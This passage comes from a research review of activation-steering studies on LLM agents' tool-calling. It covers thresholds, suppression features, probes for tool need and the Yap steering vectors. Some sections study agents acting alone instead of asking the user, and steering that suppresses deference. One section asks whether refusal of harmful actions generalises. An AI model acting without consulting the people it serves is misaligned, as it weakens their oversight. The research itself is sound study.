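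Vaidyanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a related result for patching. The further the patched activation lies from the original, the more its measured effect can depend on the state of the model's other components. Both papers give some reason to trust a threshold of 0.3 more than one of 3.

### Agent runs and requests without an action verb

An agent rarely receives requests that differ in one word, so Gong and colleagues tried the vector on two other kinds of material. The first was τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve the customer's problem. They steered the model's next decision at points in these conversations where it was about to call a tool or reply. At a coefficient of 1, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's 199 calls, and adding it started a call at 70.0% of 200 points where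 the model would have replied in text. A random vector stopped 1.5% of the calls and started none.

These figures put the threshold beyond −1 for stopping calls and below 1 for starting them. On the paired prompts, about three quarters of a unit stopped half of the calls. The model may have a stronger tendency to call a tool in the middle of a customer's problem than after a one-line request to save a file, or the vector, which came from coding prompts, may match the relevant direction less well in a long conversation about a telephone contract. The vector's length is also a source of uncertainty. In a separate test on new task domains, the researchers adjusted the length for each domain, which suggests that the gap between acting and refraining varies with the kind of task.

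The second kind of material was 600 requests phrased without a command, on coding, fact-checking, databases and other software interfaces. Qwen3-8B called a tool on many of them, and the researchers steered the model on 160 of those. Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls at a coefficient of 1 and all of them at 1.5. A random vector stopped 16.2% at 1.5. The vector therefore does more than detect particular verbs. This test only tried to stop calls, so it doesn't show how much steering it would take to start one on such a request.

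The researchers used the same two coefficients, 1 and 1.5, on all seven models. In five of them, a coefficient of 1 stopped every call, so their thresholds lie somewhere between 0 and −1. Only IBM's Granite-3.3-8B has a threshold between the two coefficients tested, with the share of calls stopped rising from 35.5% to 88.5%. Linear interpolation puts its 50% threshold at about −1.14, or about −1.11 if done in log-odds.

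Random vectors at strength 1.5 stopped anywhere from 5.4% of calls in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B to 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's calls would therefore have stopped at this strength whatever the vector's direction. Gong and colleagues don't report a random vector at strength 1 for these requests, so it is unclear how much of the complete suppression at that strength comes from simply disturbing the model. They did test random vectors at strength 1 in the customer-service runs, where a random vector stopped 17.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls and the fitted vector stopped 91.3%.

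### What the scaffold contributes

A difference between two means can't show which of the two is unusual. Action verbs might push the model towards a call, or analysis verbs might push it away from one. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how often the model calls a tool when the verb is neutral, such as *consider*, *handle* or *process*, and removed parts of the scaffold one by one. The table gives the mean probability that the first token opens a call:

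| Parts of the scaffold present | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions, tool description | 0.0000006 | 0.0000000008 |

The format template creates the tendency to call tools, and the tool description makes the model respond to the wording of the request. When the researchers removed the description but kept the role instructions and the template, the model had a 41% chance of calling a tool even when the user only wanted to discuss the code. When they replaced the description with unrelated text of the same length, the chance fell to 16%, so part of the effect of removing the description came from shortening the prompt.

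These effects are large compared with one unit of dose. Removing the template lowers the log-odds of a call on a neutral request from about 1.7 to about −14, a change of about 16. On a separate set of 300 tasks, switching from analysis verbs to action verbs raised the log-odds from about −4.8 to 7.3, a change of about 12. These figures are approximate because they come from average probabilities, but they suggest that a new template could shift a threshold by more than switching from analysis verbs to action verbs does.

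The available tool also determines which verbs count as requests to act. With the file-writing tool, *Review* led to a call on 4% of requests. When the researchers replaced that tool with one for submitting reviews, *Review* led to a call on every request, while the rate for *Write* fell from 100% to 34%. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some small edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over competing tools.

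The steering vector works partly through the format template. Three attention heads (components that bring in information from other positions) in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the template after an action verb than after an analysis verb. When Gong and colleagues added the vector at layer 24 on analysis prompts, these heads supported the tool-call marker almost as strongly as they do on action prompts. Without a template for the heads to attend to, the vector would probably have much less effect. A researcher who changes the template therefore has to measure the threshold again.

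### Calls that analysis requests suppress

With the full scaffold and a neutral verb, the model usually calls a tool, so something about *discuss* or *explore* must stop it. Gong and colleagues looked for the cause in layers 20 to 23, where the difference between the two kinds of prompt grows fastest. The MLPs account for 78% of the growth. To break down the MLPs' output, they used transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used to trace computation through MLPs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder approximates an MLP's output as a sum of many features. Each feature is active on some inputs and adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the residual stream.

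The researchers calculated how much each feature contributes to the gap between action and analysis prompts. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed twice as much in total as those more active on action prompts. Most of the features they labelled as signs of an analysis request push the stream away from calling. One of these, in layer 23, points towards words such as *nowhere*, *none* and *nothing*, and is most active on prompts with *Discuss* and *Explore*.

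The researchers then silenced the five features, out of 655,360 in the four layers, that contributed most to this suppression. With the wording unchanged, the share of analysis prompts that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead silenced randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the share was 2.5%. Silencing the five features moved the stream by only 9% of the gap. That such a small shift had a large effect fits the estimate that analysis prompts lie close to the boundary.

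Gong and colleagues conclude that action requests largely preserve a tendency created by the scaffold, while analysis requests suppress it. How dominant suppression looks depends on the baseline. In the set of 300 tasks, 100% of requests with an action verb led to a call, compared with 87% with a neutral verb and none with an analysis verb. When the request contained only the programming task, with no verb, the figure was 32%. Compared with the bare task, action verbs have a large effect of their own, and supposedly neutral verbs such as *use* and *process* may themselves encourage action. By the researchers' feature count, suppression accounts for about two thirds of the difference.

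A threshold therefore can't separate an agent's tendency to act from the suppression of that tendency, because steering reveals only their combined effect on the baseline log-odds. Suppose two agents receive the same analysis request and both have log-odds of −4, so they act in 1.8% of runs. In the first, the scaffold contributes +2 and suppression contributes −6. In the second, the scaffold contributes −4 and there is no suppression. If steering affects them equally, they have the same threshold. But if the user rephrases the request so that the suppression disappears, the first agent acts in 88% of runs and the second still acts in 1.8%.

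The same problem could arise with harmful actions. Gong and colleagues compare their finding with the refusal vector, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as the mean state on requests that the model refuses minus the mean on requests that it carries out. If an agent avoids a harmful action mainly because it recognises the request as one to refuse, a high threshold may measure the strength of the refusal. It would not predict what the agent does when the harmful step comes up during an ordinary task and nothing triggers a refusal. Measuring the threshold again, with the suppressing features silenced or the request reworded, would help to show whether refusal accounts for the high threshold.

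### Seven models at the same dose

Gong and colleagues repeated the main tests on other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. The table's figures all use a coefficient of 1 or −1 in each model's own unit. The second column gives the share of the logit gap that steering covered on the paired prompts, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted. The last column gives the contribution of features more active on analysis prompts, divided by that of features more active on action prompts.

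| Model and layer | Share of gap covered | Agent runs: calls stopped | Agent runs: calls started | Requests without a command: calls stopped | Feature ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 26 | 0.97 / 0.71 | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, 24 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, 34 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 31 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% | 1.6 |
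| Qwen3.5-9B, 31 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, 25 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, 35 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 2.1 |

The feature ratio is above 1 in all seven models, so suppression is the larger contribution in each, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. Granite is the weakest case overall. Copying its whole state from the action prompt started a call on 93.5% of analysis prompts, compared with at least 99% in the other models. On new task domains, steering worked in 43% of cases in Granite, even with the vector's length adjusted, compared with 88% to 100% in the others.

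But in the customer-service runs, subtracting Granite's vector stopped 95.5% of calls, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3-8B. On the requests without a command, the order was reversed, with 35.5% for Granite and 93.1% for Qwen3-8B. The two tests therefore give opposite results for which model's tool calls are harder to stop. Granite handled retail customers and Qwen3-8B handled telecom customers, but that difference is small compared with the variety of situations an agent meets in use.

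Within one model, steering can also stop calls much more effectively than it starts them. In the customer-service runs, subtracting the vector stopped 88.4% of Qwen3.5-4B's calls, but adding it started only 7.5%. The vector came from conversations in the same telecom setting, so unfamiliar material probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper's summary averages the two rates into 47.9%, which hides the contrast. This model's threshold for starting a call is above one full unit, but how far above is unknown.

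In the two Qwen3.5 models, the vector enters just before layer 31, the last of their 32 layers (the researchers number layers from zero). Little computation remains after that point, so steering may change the score of the tool-call marker more than it changes the decision.

### Pairs selected because they flip

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the action verb led to a call and the analysis verb led to text, and they screened the held-out pairs the same way. The complete flips at a coefficient of 1 therefore apply to prompts on which the model already makes a clear choice. The researchers acknowledge that their account of how the vector forms may not extend to prompts built in other ways. The customer-service conversations and the requests without a command were not screened this way, so the lower success rates on some of them probably give a better idea of how the vector performs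 in general.

The selection also affects the unit, which is the average gap between the two states in a pair. It removes pairs in which both prompts lead to a call or neither does, and the two states are probably closer together in those pairs. Removing them would raise the average gap, so the same push would equal fewer units. If the selection removed half the pairs for one model and a tenth for another, their units would grow by different amounts, and their thresholds would no longer be directly comparable.

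Each model's pairs also use their own list of verbs. The pairs use coding tasks for five of the models and telecom conversations for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. One unit therefore means the distance between saving and exploring a function in one model, and between two replies to a customer in another.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its main results, but a rate of 36.7% over 199 calls has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 43%, which is narrow compared with the differences between models and settings. However, this interval treats the steering vector as fixed. A different set of 300 training pairs would produce a slightly different vector, and measuring how much this changes the threshold would require refitting the vector on several such sets.

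## Why agents call tools too rarely or too often

When an agent answers in text instead of calling a tool it needs, its activations may or may not represent that need, and a steering threshold doesn't show which. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the request from the residual stream. In 2026 several groups trained probes to predict whether a request needs a tool, and the probes were often right when the models' decisions about whether to call one were wrong.

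### A small model whose calls ignore the need for a tool

In February 2026, *ASA* introduced the Activation Steering Adapter, a method for correcting such decisions without retraining the model. The main tests use Qwen2.5-1.5B on MTU-Bench, a set of requests involving code, mathematics, search and translation. A probe at layer 18 separated the requests that needed a tool from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996 (the chance that the probe scores a random request that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't). Yet the model called a tool on only 11.5% of the requests that needed one, and on 14.6% of those that didn't.

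These rates correspond to 11 and 14 calls in two groups of 96 requests, so the difference could easily be chance. The model's calls show no relation to whether it needed a tool. The paper calls this a "lazy agent" failure, which suggests that the model only needs to be pushed to call tools more often, but a lazy agent would still call more often when it needed a tool.

The AUC probably overstates how clean the internal signal is, because the researchers formed the two groups by applying filtering rules to public datasets, and a probe could score well by recognising the kind of text each rule selects. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead had each model answer each question ten times without tools, and labelled the question as needing a tool for that model if any answer was wrong. Probes predicted these labels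 only moderately well on arithmetic, and less well on the factual questions of TruthfulQA.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, also derived their labels from each model's own failures, and obtained AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their hard tasks include invented facts and trillion-scale arithmetic, which are easy to recognise as hard. All of these models therefore contain some information about whether a tool is needed, though how much depends on the questions.

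### The gate and the mixture of vectors

The adapter reads the residual stream once, at the last token of the prompt. A linear classifier, the router, assigns the request to one of the four domains, and that domain's probe estimates the probability that the request needs a tool. The gate turns this probability into a sign. It is +1 if the probability is above a fixed cut-off, −1 if the probability that no tool is needed is above the same cut-off, and 0 in between. The adapter then changes the stream at that one position:

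steered stream = stream + gate × strength × (domain vector + weight × global vector)

The part in brackets is the mixture of vectors. The global vector is the mean stream on requests that need a tool minus the mean on requests that don't. Each domain vector is the same difference computed within one domain. The researchers scaled all of these vectors to length one. They derived them from labels of whether a request needs a tool, whereas the act-versus-refrain vectors in the earlier experiments came from the model's own tendency to call one.

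At a strength of 4, the full adapter and several reduced versions gave these call rates:

| Version | Tool needed | No tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| Full adapter | 35.4% | 5.2% |
| Without the gate | 36.5% | 50.0% |
| Global vector only | 39.6% | 8.3% |
| Mismatched domain vector | 42.7% | 11.5% |
| Random vector | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The full adapter raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.50. F1 combines the share of the model's calls that were warranted with the share of warranted calls that it made. An output counts as a call only if it contains the exact call marker.

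Without the gate, the adapter adds the vector to every request, as an ordinary steering sweep does. The log-odds of a call then rose by about 1.5 on requests that needed a tool and by about 1.8 on those that didn't. Because the vector makes calls more likely on every request, a model that called tools regardless of need before steering still does so afterward, but more often. The gate corrects this by using the probe's estimate of whether a tool is needed, which is separate from the model's own decision.

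The mixture of vectors contributes less. The global vector alone and the mismatched domain vectors both gave a slightly higher F1 than the full adapter, although the mismatched vectors led to more wrong tool names. These differences are small for groups of 96 requests, but they fit Chen and colleagues' finding that one vector can steer many kinds of tool call.

The call rate on requests that needed a tool was 33%, 36% and 35% at steering strengths of 2, 3 and 4. Removing the gate raised the rate by only one percentage point, so the gate was not what kept it low. The curve levels off below 50%, so the model has no threshold in the tested range, even on requests that the probe classifies almost perfectly. Larger models responded better. In Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter raised the rate from 30% to 51% where a tool was necessary and cut it from 28% to 6% where it wasn't. The 0.5-billion-parameter model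 never called a tool, even with steering. A sweep on such a model would find no threshold because the model lacks the capability, so the result would not measure its propensity to call tools.

### An offset in models that call too often

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error in *To Call or Not to Call*. They used When2Call, where some requests leave out details that the tool requires, such as the name of the song to play, and the model should ask the user for them. Six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families made a call on 92% to 99% of the requests that warranted one, but asked for the missing details on only 2% to 42% of the requests that lacked them.

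The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find what drives the decision. Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder uses features with fixed directions, but it rebuilds the residual stream itself, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature's activation is how much of it is in the sum. For Qwen3.5-4B, whose stream has 2,560 numbers, the dictionary has 20,480 features, and at most 80 are active at a time. Because so few are active, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

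Shi and colleagues looked for features that are more active before a call and features that are more active before a question to the user. No more than about five features usually predicted the decision almost as well as the whole stream. They then reduced the two groups to one number, the margin, which is the mean activation of the call features minus the mean activation of the no-call features, and fitted

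log-odds of a call = slope × margin + offset

Qwen3.5-4B calls a tool 89% of the time when the call and no-call features are equally active. The fitted slope is 4.0 and the offset is about 2.1. If only the balance of activations mattered, the offset would be zero and the model would call half the time at equal activation. Instead, it reaches 50% only at a margin of −0.53, where the no-call features are clearly stronger. Shi and colleagues' Intrinsic Bias Hypothesis is that over-calling comes from a constant preference for calling that does not depend on how active the features are.

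The researchers calculate the correction from the fit, so they do not have to search for a steering strength. Shifting every margin by −offset / slope cancels the offset. This is the threshold formula with the margin in place of the steering coefficient. To produce the shift, they add a weighted sum of feature directions to the stream throughout generation. Most of this sum weakens the call features, and the rest strengthens the no-call features.

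| Model | Call rate at equal activation | Calls when it should | Asks when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 99% | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 86% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 93% | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% |

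Overall accuracy rose by 0.8 to 5.1 points in the Qwen and Ministral models, hardly changed in Gemma-3-4B and fell by 1.6 points in Gemma-3-1B. In the Gemma models the features barely distinguish warranted calls from unwarranted ones, so a shift along them can do little to improve accuracy.

The best support for the hypothesis is that the correction removed far more warranted calls with low margins than with high ones, as a constant push should. In the five models other than Gemma-3-1B, it removed 14.7% of the warranted calls in the lowest quarter of margins, but only 0.07% of those in the highest quarter.

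### How constant the offset is

Part of the offset simply reflects how often these models call tools. If the margin did not affect the decision, the fitted offset would equal the log-odds of the overall call rate. Gemma-3-1B called a tool in 97% of the responses used to find its features, so almost any fit would give it a large positive offset.

The size of the offset also depends on the autoencoders used to measure it. Shi and colleagues retrained the autoencoders with a different layer, sparsity or random seed, while keeping the models and their responses the same. The offset remained positive in 34 of 36 settings, but in Ministral-3-8B the call rate at equal activation ranged from 43% to 91%. The point of equal activation depends on which call and no-call features are compared, so a weak set of no-call features shifts it.

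The offset also varies with the task. On 100 requests from another benchmark, ACEBench, with the features held fixed, Qwen3.5-4B's call rate at equal activation was 76% (95% interval 65% to 84%) instead of 89%. In log-odds, the offset fell from about 2.1 to 1.1.

Cheng and colleagues observed larger changes within a single model. From their counts, the models called a tool at these rates:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed / not needed | TruthfulQA: needed / not needed |
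|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% / 45% | 32% / 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% / 15% | 40% / 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% / 14% | 43% / 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% / 31% | 26% / 17% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far more readily than the search engine, whether or not it needed them, while Qwen3-4B called the search engine more readily. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no single, uniform bias explains the errors. Their results are still compatible with an offset that differs by task, which would shift the log-odds of calling a tool equally whether or not a question needed one. Between arithmetic and TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B's log-odds fell by roughly similar amounts, 1.9 on questions that needed a tool and 1.3 on the others.

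### Whether a direct estimate can replace a sweep

If a fit to unsteered behaviour gives the offset, a researcher might skip the sweep. On ACEBench, Shi and colleagues compared their calculated correction with a plain difference-of-means vector whose strength they had chosen by trying four coefficients on When2Call. Averaged over four models, the calculated correction reached 83.75% accuracy and the tuned vector 82.75%, a difference of four requests in 400. The calculation doesn't save much computing time, however, because training one autoencoder took about four GPU-hours, about as long as the steering experiments on one model.

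The fit also needs examples of both decisions, calling a tool and asking for details. On ACEBench, Gemma-3-1B made a call in all 99 responses that the judge could classify as either, so the researchers could not estimate its offset. The fit also cannot give an offset for an agent that never acts in the unsteered runs, so it does not help with the rare actions for which a threshold would be most useful.

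A researcher could instead fit the slope and offset on ordinary requests, measure the margin in the situation that matters, and calculate the log-odds of acting. This assumes the offset is the same in both situations, but Qwen3.5-4B's offset halved between two benchmarks for the same kind of decision. A sweep avoids this assumption by steering the agent in the situation itself, but it assumes that the line stays straight.

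The offset is also only one part of the baseline b, which for a single request equals slope × margin + offset. A steering threshold reflects the whole sum.

### Evidence plus an offset

The experiments suggest a common formula, close to Dong and colleagues' slope and criterion, in which the log-odds of a call equal a weight times the evidence for calling, plus an offset. The Qwen3.5 and Ministral models fit it well, with a positive weight and an offset that is too high. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits only in a degenerate way, with a weight on need close to zero. Its offset is low, but raising the offset alone produced more unwanted calls than wanted ones. Llama-3.2-3B has a similar problem on arithmetic, where it calls the calculator slightly more often when it doesn't need it than when it does.

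"Evidence" also means different things in the two studies. The probe in *ASA* predicts whether a request needs a tool. Shi and colleagues chose features that predict what the model does, so their margin is close to the decision by construction and could miss a need that the model represents but does not act on. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the probe directions for need and for calling were nearly at right angles in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt. Most mismatches between need and action arose after a probe could already read the need correctly. A vector built from labels of need may therefore give a different threshold for the same agent than one built from calls.

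Prompts mostly change the offset. When Shi and colleagues told Ministral-3-8B to ask before acting if details were missing, its rate of asking correctly rose by 45 points, but its rate of making necessary calls fell by 56 points. Sun and colleagues asked models to use tools sparingly, and in Qwen3-4B each avoided call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. They got better results by giving the model evidence about whether the task needed a tool. They used a probe to predict this, then began the model's response with a sentence stating the prediction, which reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

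A sweep can measure the weight and the offset separately if the researcher draws one curve for requests that warrant the action and another for requests that don't. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B has log-odds of 1.1 where it needs the calculator and −0.2 where it doesn't. With an assumed sensitivity of 2 per unit, its thresholds would be −0.57 and 0.11. For Llama-3.2-3B they would be 0.54 and 0.39, so the threshold would be higher where the calculator is needed, when it should be lower. A single curve over all the requests would show that Llama-3.2-3B is less ready to call, but not that its calls don't follow the need.

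## Asking the user or acting alone: an agent on a 35-billion-parameter model

Most experiments on tool calls test a single choice between calling a tool and replying in text. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent over whole tasks of up to five turns. The agent could search the web, run code, and read or write files. It could also ask the user for help, which it mostly did without steering. It could therefore refrain from acting either by asking a question or by calling no tool. As the steering dose increased, the agent acted more often, then less often.

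### The agent and its scenarios

The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Yap, working alone, used 50 scenarios from coding, research, communication and data analysis. The agent ran each scenario once without steering and once in each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. Yap tested only this model, so nobody knows yet whether other agents produce similar curves.

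In the 50 unsteered runs, the agent made 67 tool calls. Of these, 52 (78%) were questions to the user and the rest were web searches. Nineteen runs (38%) contained no tool call. The agent asks questions by calling a tool named *ask_user*, so a question written as ordinary text does not count, and some of the 19 runs may also have ended in a question.

Other studies have found that agents ask too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which all ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking. As with other tool calls, how often agents ask depends on the prompt. In *AgentHabit* (2026), an added instruction raised the rate at which Gemma 4 31B asked questions in both phases of a task from 6.3% to 52.7%.

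*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats asking as worthwhile when the assistant is unsure what the user wants and a mistake would have serious consequences, and acting as better when the user can easily correct the result. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case where the agent should hold back with a variant where it should act. Yap's measures do not separate these two kinds of case, so the curves show how readily the agent acts alone but not whether it does so when it should.

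### How Yap made the five vectors

Yap made one vector for each of five traits: autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration (willingness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty) and deference. Yap used 1,520 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt meant to bring out a trait strongly and one meant to bring it out weakly. Yap recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and converted it into features with sparse autoencoders at nine places in the model. For each trait, Yap kept the autoencoder whose features differed most between the two kinds of prompt, relative to how much that difference varied.

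A probe then learned to predict from the features whether a prompt was of the strong or the weak kind. It was a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. To turn the probe into a steering vector, Yap multiplied each feature's direction in the residual stream by its weight and added up the results:

vector = sum over all features of (probe weight × feature direction)

An autoencoder of this type keeps only the most active features (64 in the middle layers), so raising a chosen feature inside the autoencoder instead would have no effect if the feature stayed below the cut-off.

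This construction makes coefficients hard to compare between vectors. When the two groups lie farther apart, a difference of means is longer, but a regression tends to give a shorter vector because small weights are enough to separate them. The autonomy vector has a length of 10.6 and the deference vector 28.5, so a coefficient of 2 is a much larger push for deference than for autonomy.

### The autonomy curve

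Yap calls every tool call other than a question to the user "proactive". With the autonomy vector added at every position, the averages per run were:

| Coefficient | Questions | Proactive calls | Proactive share of calls | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 95% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 99% | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |
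| 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |

At a coefficient of 1, the agent acted more and asked more questions. Weak steering seems to encourage tool calls of every kind, including questions, while stronger steering replaces questions with actions. The rise in questions could be chance (p = 0.21). Steering only the prompt gave a similar figure for questions, 1.52, but Yap compared both results with the same 50 unsteered runs, so an unusually low baseline would produce both rises.

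The threshold depends on what counts as acting. If any tool call counts, the agent acts in 62% of runs without steering, so the 50% threshold is at a negative steering strength, which Yap did not test. The same rate falls back below 50% between strengths 3 and 5, when the agent stops calling tools altogether. The proactive share of calls crosses 50% at about 1.2, interpolated between 1 and 2. The average number of proactive calls is a count, so it has no 50% point. The level halfway between its baseline and its peak could serve as the threshold instead, but the curve crosses that level twice, at about 1.3 on the way up and between 3 and 5 on the way down.

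The onset is no clearer, because it depends on the significance level. At a coefficient of 1, the increase in proactive calls has an effect size of 0.47 (Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation among runs). With 50 runs in each group, a simple t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The onset is therefore at or below 1 with the usual level of 0.05, but at 2 with the level of 0.0014 that Yap uses to allow for 35 comparisons.

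### Tool-use eagerness and the three curve shapes

The vector for tool-use eagerness, again added at every position, gave a different curve:

| Coefficient | Questions | Proactive calls | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

The average number of proactive calls rises at every step, but the share of runs with any call falls from 62% to 48% at a coefficient of 1 and 42% at 2, then rises to 74%. The share therefore crosses 50% twice. A researcher who stopped at 2 and counted runs would conclude that the vector suppresses tool use. With 50 runs per coefficient, the drop from 62% to 42% is only just larger than chance would explain, but steering the prompt alone produced a larger drop, with 16% of runs containing a call at a coefficient of 2.

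The average of 4.00 calls is also less impressive than it looks, because the number of calls varied widely between runs. The effect size of only 0.39 implies a standard deviation of about 13. At least one run must have contained dozens of calls, although no run had more than five turns. Web searches made up 88% of all calls at this dose, so part of the apparent eagerness may come from a few runs in which the agent repeated the same kind of call many times.

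Yap sorts the five curves into three shapes. Autonomy and deference follow an inverted U, and tool-use eagerness goes through what Yap calls a phase transition. Persistence and risk calibration show pure suppression, in which the agent stops asking questions but takes no other action in their place. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the vector's length or layer predicted the shape. *What Can We Actually Steer?* also reports exceptions to the inverted U outside agents. A few traits, mainly of formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

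A threshold has a single value only if the curve rises throughout the range of doses. Using a slope instead doesn't solve the problem, because the slope depends on which doses the researcher includes. This is partly why Pinto rejects slope ratios for comparing agents with chat models. For curves like Yap's, a researcher would have to define an action in advance, report each crossing and its direction, and include enough doses between 0 and 3 to see any dip.

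### Whether the five vectors share an agency axis

At a coefficient of 2, all five vectors made the agent ask less. Yap concludes that they all act on one "agency axis", a general disposition to act independently instead of deferring to the user. Part of the evidence is an autonomy score that counts any run without a question as autonomous. A run with no tool calls therefore also counts as autonomous, even if its output is incoherent.

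Yap reports this score only as effect sizes, but they imply the underlying rates. The largest effect, 1.29, is what results if 27 of the 50 unsteered runs and all 50 steered runs contain no question, and the same baseline reproduces the other effects. The third column of the table gives the rates inferred in this way:

| Vector, at coefficient 2 | Effect on autonomy score | Runs without a question | Effect on proactive calls | Effect on number of turns |
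|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 100% | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 100% | 0.26 | −0.49 |

The persistence and risk vectors have the highest autonomy scores, but they hardly increased proactive calls and they shortened the runs. The agent stopped asking the user and mostly did nothing instead. The autonomy vector at a coefficient of 10, where the agent never calls a tool, would also score 1.29.

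A better score would count only runs in which the agent takes at least one action and asks no question. Of the 27 unsteered runs without a question, 19 contained no calls, which leaves 8 runs (16%) in which the agent acted alone. With the autonomy vector at 2 or 3, this rate was about 60%. The vector therefore made the agent act alone more often, and the threshold on this score lies between 0 and 2. But the rate levels off only about ten percentage points above the 50% line, and with 50 runs the standard error is about seven points, so repeating the experiment might show no threshold.

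The vectors are nearly orthogonal. The highest cosine similarity between any two is 0.086, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Most of the vectors act at different layers, so their low similarity is hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer and have a similarity of −0.065. If there is an agency axis, it is a pattern in the agent's behaviour rather than a single direction in its activations. Yap suggests that the model decides whether to ask or act at a single point, and that steering in many directions can change that decision.

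Another explanation is that any strong steering disrupts the agent's habit of asking. Two of the vectors moved their own trait the wrong way. The persistence vector led to fewer turns. The deference vector should make the agent more deferential, by Yap's description, but it led to fewer questions. Yap's idea of deference includes taking instructions literally and not challenging the user, so a more deferential agent might ask less. If so, the number of questions is a poor measure of deference.

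Steering with a random vector of equal length would help decide between these explanations, but Yap reports no such control. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered models towards correct answers and reports a total effect of 9.1 percentage points for a learned direction and −0.8 for a random one. But in Gong and colleagues' tests, a random vector stopped most tool calls in Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same family as Yap's. If a random vector also stopped Yap's agent from asking most of its questions, the shared axis would largely be a shared sensitivity to disturbance.

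Disturbance is less likely to explain the actions that replaced the questions. The unsteered agent never ran code, but with the autonomy vector at 2, running code made up 48% of its 111 calls and web searches 44%. Merely disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce about 50 well-formed calls to a tool it had not used before. The autonomy vector is therefore the best candidate for measuring readiness to act, and the case for a single axis behind all five traits is weaker.

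### Steering the prompt and steering the output

Yap also tested when the push has to occur. A model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its output one token at a time, and a researcher can add the vector in either phase or in both. For the autonomy vector at a coefficient of 2, the averages per run were:

| Phase steered | Questions | Proactive calls | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|
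| Neither | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Generation only | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Both | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |

Steering only during generation had no statistically detectable effect. Yap concludes that the processing of the prompt determines whether the model asks or acts. Three quarters of this model's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. Yap proposes that this summary carries the decision into the output.

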